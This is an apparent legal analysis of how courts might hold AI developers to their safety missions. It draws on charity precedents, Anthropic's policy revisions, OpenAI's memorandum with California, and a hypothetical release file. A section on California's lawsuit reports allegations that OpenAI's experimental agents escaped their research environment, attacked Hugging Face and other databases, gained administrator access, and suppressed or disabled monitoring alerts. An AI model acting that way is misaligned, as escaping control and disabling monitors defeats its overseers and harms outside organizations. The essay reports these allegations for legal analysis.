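The best precedents for abandonment are three cases about medical charities whose boards wanted to do something else. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (Supreme Court of California, 1964), the charity's articles said it would run "an osteopathic medical and surgical college". It had done so since 1914 and raised money from osteopaths on that basis. In 1961 its board resolved to seek accreditation as a conventional medical school and took "osteopathic" out of the college's name. Three of the 26 trustees sued. The attorney general had reviewed the plan and decided not to act because he thought it would not harm the public interest.

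The court said he had applied the wrong test, because a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, however useful the alternative. The board argued that its articles covered "all branches of learning" about health. The court replied that, on the facts alleged, the college could teach conventional medicine only as far as this helped to train osteopaths. The court did not find a breach, but it allowed the claim to proceed so that a trial could decide whether the planned change of emphasis went too far. The college stayed a conventional medical school and is now part of the University of California, Irvine.

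The California Court of Appeal's *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* went further, because the facts were undisputed. The charity had leased its hospital to a business for 25 years, at a minimum rent that rose to $1 million a year, and planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for the poor. The judges looked first at the charity's name, which included the word "hospital", and then at its list of purposes, each of which they concluded assumed a working hospital. The charity had run one from 1927 to 1971, had told the tax authorities that this was its business, and had asked the public to help fund it.

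The judges assumed that the clinics would be a good use of charitable money, but held that the charity could keep its assets only if it kept running a hospital. If it stopped, the assets would go to the successors named in its articles.

In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), decided by Justice Bernard Fried, New York law required the hospital to get court approval before selling nearly all its assets. The board therefore had to show that the sale would promote the hospital's purposes, and the attorney general did not have to prove a breach. The certificate listed those purposes in detail, including a hospital in New York City, treatment of the eye, ear, nose and throat, and a school for postgraduate training.

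The board had decided within about five weeks to sell, on the advice of a firm that would earn 1% of the value of any deal. The firm's report proposed to "reprioritize" the mission. Before the board asked the court for approval, two other hospital groups had offered to keep the hospital open. Fried refused to approve the sale. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, a board may liquidate its assets for a new mission only as "a carefully chosen last resort".

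### What made those purposes enforceable

All three charities' purposes named a particular kind of institution, so a judge could tell whether it still existed. Each had run that institution for more than 40 years, and the proposed replacement was clearly of a different kind. In the Queen of Angels case, both sides agreed that an outpatient clinic does not serve the same function as a hospital.

OpenAI's purpose is to achieve a result, ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". If the company loosens its framework and releases a riskier model, it is still in the same business and hasn't closed anything comparable to a hospital. The OpenAI Foundation would look much more like the New York hospital if it sold its controlling shares to the highest bidder and spent the proceeds on scholarships.

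Critics can cite *Holt* for the point that a change of emphasis may be enough for a breach even if the organization's general field stays the same. Anthropic's purpose is to develop AI "responsibly", and that word limits the activity in much the way "osteopathic" limited the college. But osteopathy was a separate profession with its own schools, so witnesses could have told a court what an osteopathic college teaches. Experts disagree much more about what responsible AI development requires, and Anthropic is also not a charity.

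### Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, replacing version 2.2 from May 2025. Anthropic's largest change was to its central promise. In the old introduction, it called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the new one, it recommends strong protections for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

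| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model needs safeguards that aren't ready | Use equally strong interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Training comparable models before the required security is in place | Pause until it is | The same two situations |
| A model that could dramatically speed up AI research | At least enough security to stop theft by states | Roughly that level of security, as a recommendation for the industry |
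| Telling the board and the Trust about a decision to go ahead | Before going ahead | Promptly after approving the Risk Report |
| Telling the US government that a model needs more than basic protections | Promised | No equivalent promise |

GovAI pointed out that Anthropic had changed the starting point for future protections without lowering those already in place. Under the old policy, the company began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI's researchers thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still came to view the rewrite fairly favorably, partly because they had doubted that the company would ever pause.

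Under both versions, the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust, and neither version requires a stockholder vote or a regulator's consent. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to update the public text before a change took effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it came into force, so any lapse lasted a few hours at most. Version 3.0 allows publication on the same day a change takes effect.

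Rewriting the framework did not change Anthropic's legal purpose. A plaintiff would also struggle to show that the rewrite breached that purpose, because deleting a promise endangers nobody until the company does something the promise would have prevented. If Anthropic released a model that it could not have released under version 2.2, a plaintiff would do better to challenge the release than the rewrite.

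### OpenAI's deletion of "safely"

OpenAI's nonprofit described its mission on its tax return for 2023 as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The new wording omitted both "safely" and the reference to financial return, though Fortune's account of the change concentrated on "safely".

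The nonprofit's legal purpose did not change. Its certificate has used the newer wording since April 2020, and "safely" appears in neither that purpose clause nor the one from 2015. The 2024 return therefore matches the certificate better than the 2023 return did. A charity can reword the mission summary on its tax return without a board vote or a filing in Delaware. The form has a separate question about significant changes to governing documents.

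By contrast, OpenAI did change its legal purpose in 2020, when it removed the aim of open source from the certificate.

The earlier tax returns remain evidence that OpenAI understood its purpose to include safety, and OpenAI can't withdraw them by writing something different later. The California Court of Appeal relied on similar evidence when it considered what the Queen of Angels charity had told the tax authorities. Statements from the years when OpenAI was raising most of its donations would probably count most. A plaintiff might also argue that the deletion shows a loss of interest in safety. That is possible, but OpenAI could answer that it was only copying its certificate, and that in October 2025 it had agreed to let its directors consider only the Mission on safety issues.

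### Which changes OpenAI must report

OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General requires notice of some changes but not others.

| Change | What the memorandum requires |
| --- | --- |
| The PBC's mission, as stated in its certificate | The nonprofit's written approval, and 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the nonprofit gives it |
| The safety committee's authority, if the change is material | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
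| The contract that gives the committee its approval right | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
| The thresholds or safeguards in the Preparedness Framework | Nothing |
| The mission summary on a tax return | Nothing |

The 21-day period can run longer than 21 days because a notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed. The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review certain transactions. But he has no veto, so if he objected to a new mission, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court.

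The memorandum doesn't expressly require notice if the nonprofit changes the mission in its own certificate. But it says the two missions will be identical, so the nonprofit would have to either change the PBC's mission too, which requires notice, or explain why the two no longer matched.

An edit to the framework could also require notice if it took power away from the committee. If OpenAI only raised the level of hacking ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, the memorandum would not require it to tell the attorney general, although SB 53 might require it to publish an explanation if the change affected its other framework. If the same edit also let the chief executive release such models without the committee's approval, OpenAI would have to give notice first, because the edit would materially change the committee's authority. A company could avoid giving notice by leaving the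 committee's powers alone and weakening the thresholds it applies, but the committee could still halt a release that met those thresholds.

### Many small weakenings

Anthropic has loosened its policy in small ways as well as large ones. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full evaluations to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, Claude Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people the standard had to stop. In July 2026, according to the policy's changelog, it stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

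Other changes strengthened the framework. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, and in April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. A plaintiff who listed only the changes that weakened the framework would give a misleading account.

But a series of small changes can add up to abandonment. Suppose a laboratory's framework requires three outside tests before each release. The laboratory removes one test a year, each time for a plausible reason, until none is left after three years. Each edit looks minor compared with the previous year's text, but comparing the first and last versions shows that the whole requirement has gone. A court should make both comparisons, but it should mainly compare the purpose with what the laboratory now does. If the laboratory runs better tests of its own, it may be serving its purpose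 as well as ever, but the reasons for the individual edits hardly matter if nobody tests the models.

The hospital cases support this approach. The New York hospital gave up some of its beds in 1993 in favor of outpatient surgery, and in 1995 it opened a clinic in Harlem that sent patients to the main building. Fried did not fault either step, but he refused approval when the board proposed to close the hospital that those changes were supposed to support. The Queen of Angels charity had likewise run a clinic alongside its hospital for decades, and the court said the charity could keep using some of its money for other things. A charity can therefore change a great deal as long as it keeps pursuing its primary purpose.

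For an AI developer, it is hardest to decide what counts as still pursuing the purpose. Anthropic's written promises are weaker than in 2023, but its models now run behind classifiers and access controls that it did not have then. The models are also far more dangerous. A court could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it counted safeguards or promises. It would do better to ask whether the protections have kept up with the danger, although that requires expert evidence and leaves the court plenty of room to defer to the board.

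Gradual change also makes it harder to know when to sue, as Musk's defeat showed. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so he can wait longer than a donor can. But an injunction is much more useful before a dangerous release than ten years after the first small edit to the framework.

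## What evidence would tie a release decision to a breach of the mission

Anyone can compare two published versions of a safety framework, but a lawsuit over a release depends mainly on the company's private documents. The plaintiff has to reconstruct what information the decision-makers had when they approved the release, and why they approved it.

### Six facts to prove

| Fact | Likely source | Common weakness |
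| --- | --- | --- |
| What the framework required on that date | Archived versions and changelogs | The company may dispute what the text meant |
| What the company did | Risk reports, system cards, test logs | The company wrote the public documents and chose what to include |
| Who decided | Minutes of the board and the safety committee | An officer may have decided alone, without minutes |
| What they knew | Board papers, staff warnings, whistleblowers | A warning may never have reached the people who decided |
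| Why they went ahead | Minutes, internal messages, testimony under oath | People seldom write down a bad reason, and lawyers edit minutes |
| What harm or risk followed | Incident reports, outside tests, expert witnesses | Experts disagree, and a lucky release can look like a safe one |

The framework's text is the easiest thing to establish. Anthropic keeps a changelog, and web archives store dated copies of many companies' pages. But an archived copy shows when the public could read a version, not when the board approved it. Anthropic may publish a new version and release a model under it on the same day, so a case could depend on which came first.

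System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are incomplete evidence of what a company did. The Midas Project could read in one that OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, but it could not check which safeguards were running inside the company. A plaintiff needs internal logs to establish that.

The directors may not have made the release decision themselves. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive can make the final decision, and at Anthropic two officers normally decide. A plaintiff suing the directors would then have to show that they knew about the release and allowed it. Because OpenAI's safety committee has an approval right, there should at least be a record of whether it approved.

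How much harm a plaintiff has to prove depends on the remedy. A serious risk can be enough for an injunction against a planned release. A stockholder suing for damages has to prove a loss to the company itself, and an accident that hurts people outside the company may cost it very little.

### What stockholders can inspect

Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a stockholder can inspect certain company records before deciding whether to sue. There is no minimum holding, so one Anthropic share is enough. The stockholder needs a proper purpose, and investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if there is some evidence of it. Delaware courts call this fairly low standard a "credible basis". A general worry about AI would not meet it, but a system card in which the company admitted skipping a required test probably would.

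Whether a case survives can depend on whether the plaintiffs inspected the company's records. The Blue Bell plaintiffs used the company's minutes to show that its board had not regularly discussed food safety, and the Boeing plaintiffs obtained tens of thousands of documents before they filed their main complaint. The stockholders who sued over MPower's financing, by contrast, never asked for records.

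Delaware's legislature narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Stockholders can now normally get the minutes of the board and its committees, the materials they received in connection with actions they took, and questionnaires about directors' independence. They can normally get managers' emails only if they show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential. If the company kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce the closest equivalent.

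These limits could matter a great deal at Anthropic. Its officers must send the board their decision on each Risk Report, along with internal feedback, but the board usually doesn't have to vote. Anthropic could therefore argue that the feedback was not material to any board action and that stockholders have no right to see it. A stockholder would answer that the board acted by letting the decision stand, but that is harder to argue when the minutes record no discussion.

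At OpenAI, the safety committee belongs to the Foundation, so its minutes are the charity's records. An investor in the PBC could probably get them only if the PBC's board had received copies, and the Foundation has no stockholders who could ask for them. The Foundation is a stockholder of the PBC, though, so it can use section 220 to inspect the PBC's own records if its directors want to.

### Subpoenas and insiders

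An attorney general can obtain more than board papers. California's attorney general can demand a charity's records before filing a lawsuit, at a stage when a stockholder would still be looking for enough facts to avoid dismissal.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general also joined a 15-state coalition demanding answers from OpenAI about the July attack (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

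Whistleblowers are most useful for telling investigators what to ask for. An employee's statement that "everyone knew" a model was dangerous will not prove much about what each director knew. But if the employee can say that the head of testing sent the board a memo on a particular date, investigators can subpoena that memo. SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general.

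If directors asked their lawyers whether a release would break the framework, the answer would be the most revealing document, but even an attorney general may not get it. Such advice is normally privileged, so the company can refuse to hand it over. The directors might have to give up that protection if they defended themselves by saying they relied on the advice.

### Why knowledge and motive matter more than the breach

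A missing safeguard rarely proves a breach of the mission, because an honest board may also leave it out. Suppose two companies release identical models without the same required test. The first company's directors studied the results of the other tests, concluded that the missing one would add little, and wanted a medical tool to reach patients sooner. The second company's directors believed their staff's warning that the model would do more harm than good, but wanted to raise the share price before a stock offering. Both companies broke the same rule and exposed the public to the same danger, but only the second company's directors clearly betrayed their mission.

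Proof that a board broke its framework may add little to the case that it put money ahead of its mission. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance it did so is 10% before any evidence, and that boards that put money first are twice as likely as others to break their frameworks. Proof of a breach then raises the chance to about 18%. If the minutes also show that the directors discussed only revenue, and that is ten times as likely at a board that put money first as at others, the chance rises to about 69%. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which in this example would be possible only with the minutes.

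Courts' deference to directors also depends on the directors' own conduct rather than on the company's compliance. Knowledge and motive matter much less in a claim under SB 53, or under a safety rule in the certificate of incorporation or a contract.

A director who has read alarming test results may know that a model is dangerous without knowing that the framework required another test before release. Evidence of this helps support a claim that the director knowingly threatened the mission, but not a claim that the director knowingly broke the law. If the director knew about the requirement but had never seen the results, the evidence helps support only the second claim.

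A challenge to a release needs evidence of what the directors knew about a particular model in a particular week, and executives' public warnings are poor evidence of that. Four advocacy groups cited such warnings when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX on November 12, 2026, asking a California court to restrain the companies under the state's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

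Most decisions have mixed motives. Even under OpenAI's mission-only clause, a court might overlook a passing remark about lost sales if it did not affect the decision.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, and his office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The case concerns how OpenAI tests models, not a decision to release one, but it is the closest thing so far to a public examination of what OpenAI knew about a danger. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

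In the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta describes an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents were running on experimental models and should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. He says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other organizations' databases and, in a separate incident, gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

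The allegation closest to a breach of a safety framework is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Bonta doesn't identify those policies in the complaint's opening paragraphs. They could include the Preparedness Framework, or they could just be rules for securing test computers. Someone suing over the mission would have to name the policy, quote the version in force, and show which requirement OpenAI missed.

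Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a sign means knowing about it, but the allegation could also be true if OpenAI was only careless. Even proof that staff ignored the signs would not show that any director had seen them.

According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, quotes him as blaming the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The number is alarming, but how much it proves depends on how serious each incident was. A plaintiff could best use it to show a pattern. If the directors learned of the tenth incident and changed nothing before the eightieth, that would be much stronger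 evidence against them than the total.

Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Developers may publish less if their disclosures can be used against them in this way, which would be a pity.

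The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation that the company repeatedly obstructed the state's investigations. A limited response doesn't prove that the missing documents are damning, since companies often resist broad requests. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get them, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other.

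OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. That could help OpenAI show good faith after July, but it doesn't address the allegations about what OpenAI knew beforehand.

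### What a charitable-purpose claim would add

In the opening paragraphs of his complaint, Bonta doesn't mention OpenAI's charitable purpose, the Preparedness Framework, SB 53 or the 2025 memorandum. Some of these could still come into the case through the unfair competition law. But neither of his two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, requires him to prove that anyone breached the Mission.

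To show that a statement was misleading under the unfair competition law, the state has to prove that it was likely to deceive people, but not that OpenAI meant to. To prove a public nuisance, it has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. A judge would weigh the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of OpenAI's conduct, and so would examine the danger more directly than courts usually do in cases about directors' duties.

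To prove a charitable-purpose claim, Bonta would also have to identify a decision or failure by people who owe a duty to the charity, such as the Foundation's directors or its safety committee, and show what they knew when they acted. He would then have to show either that they considered something other than the Mission or that the testing threatened the Mission so clearly that they could not validly allow it. The alleged culture of putting growth before safety lends some support to such a claim, but it does not establish why any director voted a particular way.

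The safety committee's minutes could tie a release decision to a breach of the mission. Suppose they show that the committee received a report in May that agents had escaped twice, and decided against stricter controls because the controls would delay a product launch. Bonta could use those minutes under both the memorandum and charity law. If the committee had never received any report, he would need to explain why its members hadn't asked for one, and his claim would be about oversight.

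He might not have to start again in another court. Disputes under the memorandum go to the same San Francisco court, and a plaintiff can often add claims to an existing lawsuit. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) included both unfair competition and breach of charitable trust, so one complaint can contain both theories.

The choice of claim also affects where the money goes. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be up to $200,000 per defendant. Counting every customer OpenAI misled could make the total far higher. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to and to change how it works. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of assets dedicated to the Mission, which a court in a charity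 case would normally try to protect.

### Why Musk's jury heard little about AI safety

The judge in Musk's case against OpenAI kept most evidence about the dangers of AI out of the trial, and the explanation lies in the promises Musk was suing over. Proof that AI might cause a catastrophe doesn't make it more likely that OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit or to be open source. (If anything, such proof gives OpenAI a good reason for not publishing its technology.)

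Federal judges can also exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to distract or prejudice a jury. After days of testimony about human extinction, jurors might have punished OpenAI for building AI at all, or just as easily turned against Musk, who owned a rival developer. The court still admitted some evidence about safety, including Zico Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's safety committee.

The exclusion doesn't mean that safety lies outside OpenAI's purpose, or that a court found its models safe. Another judge might still admit test results in a case about a dangerous release, where the dispute would center on what the tests showed and who read them. But plaintiffs who plead a broken promise about corporate form should expect the court to exclude evidence that AI is dangerous.

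A plaintiff who pleaded a breach of safety would still face limits on evidence. A judge might admit a report on how often a particular model's safeguards failed but exclude a famous scientist's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Unfair prejudice is less of a concern in Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a judge decides the case without a jury.

### A release file of six documents

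Suppose a company has OpenAI's structure and the same clause requiring directors to consider only the Mission when deciding safety issues. On May 22 it releases a new model to the public. A plaintiff eventually obtains six documents.

| Date | Document | Support for a breach of the mission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2 | The framework, which forbids releasing a model that can help novices make biological weapons until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards | Weak: it proves the rule and nothing about the decision |
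| May 11 | A test report to the chief executive: the model gives novices real help, and its safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attacks | Moderate: it proves the danger and one person's knowledge of it |
| May 14 | A researcher's email to every director, attaching the report and warning that the outside test needs three more weeks and that an earlier release would break the framework | Strong on knowledge, silent on motive |
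| May 18 | A message from the finance chief to the chief executive: waiting would cost $400 million | Moderate: it shows a commercial motive in someone who had no vote |
| May 20 | Board minutes: the directors discussed the $400 million for ten minutes and approved the release, giving no reason for skipping the outside test | Very strong: it shows who decided and on what grounds |
| June 12 | The laboratory's report: the safeguards failed in 30 of 100 attacks | Weak on what the directors knew in May, but strong on the need for a remedy |

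With only the framework and the laboratory's report, the plaintiff could prove that the company broke its rule and that the model was dangerous, but that would probably not be enough. The researcher's email makes it very difficult for the directors to claim ignorance, and the minutes show that they considered something the certificate required them to ignore. Together, the six documents would make a strong case against the directors.

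The same file would be weaker evidence against Anthropic's directors, who are allowed to discuss $400 million and could use the email to show that they were informed. The plaintiff would have to rely on the lack of any discussion of the people at risk.

In another version of this case, only the minutes of May 20 are different. The directors spend two hours on the test report and question the researcher. They learn that all 12 failures relied on one trick, that engineers have since blocked it, and that a repeat test produced one failure in 100. They decide that waiting three weeks would add little safety and would delay vaccine research. They refuse to hear the revenue forecast, and they agree to withdraw the model if the outside laboratory finds more than five failures.

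The company has still broken its framework, and the May 11 report still proves that the model could help a novice. But the researcher's email now helps show that the directors heard the objection and answered it. The finance chief's message is now much weaker evidence, because nothing connects it to the vote. The laboratory's 30 failures suggest that the directors were badly wrong in May, but not that they were disloyal. On this evidence, a claim that the release itself breached the mission would probably fail.

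However, the June report matters more than before because 30 failures is six times the limit the directors set. If the model is still on sale in July and nobody has recorded a reason, the plaintiff should sue over the failure to withdraw the model rather than over its release.

A judge would also want to know when the new minutes were written. Boards often approve minutes weeks after a meeting, so a late date proves little by itself. But if a lawyer added the passage about vaccine research on June 15, three days after the laboratory's report, and no earlier draft or message mentions it, the finance chief's message again becomes the best evidence of the real reason. False minutes would also hurt the directors more than minutes that gave no reasons.

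If this were the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow, good minutes would not protect the directors, because the researcher had told them in writing that the release would breach it.
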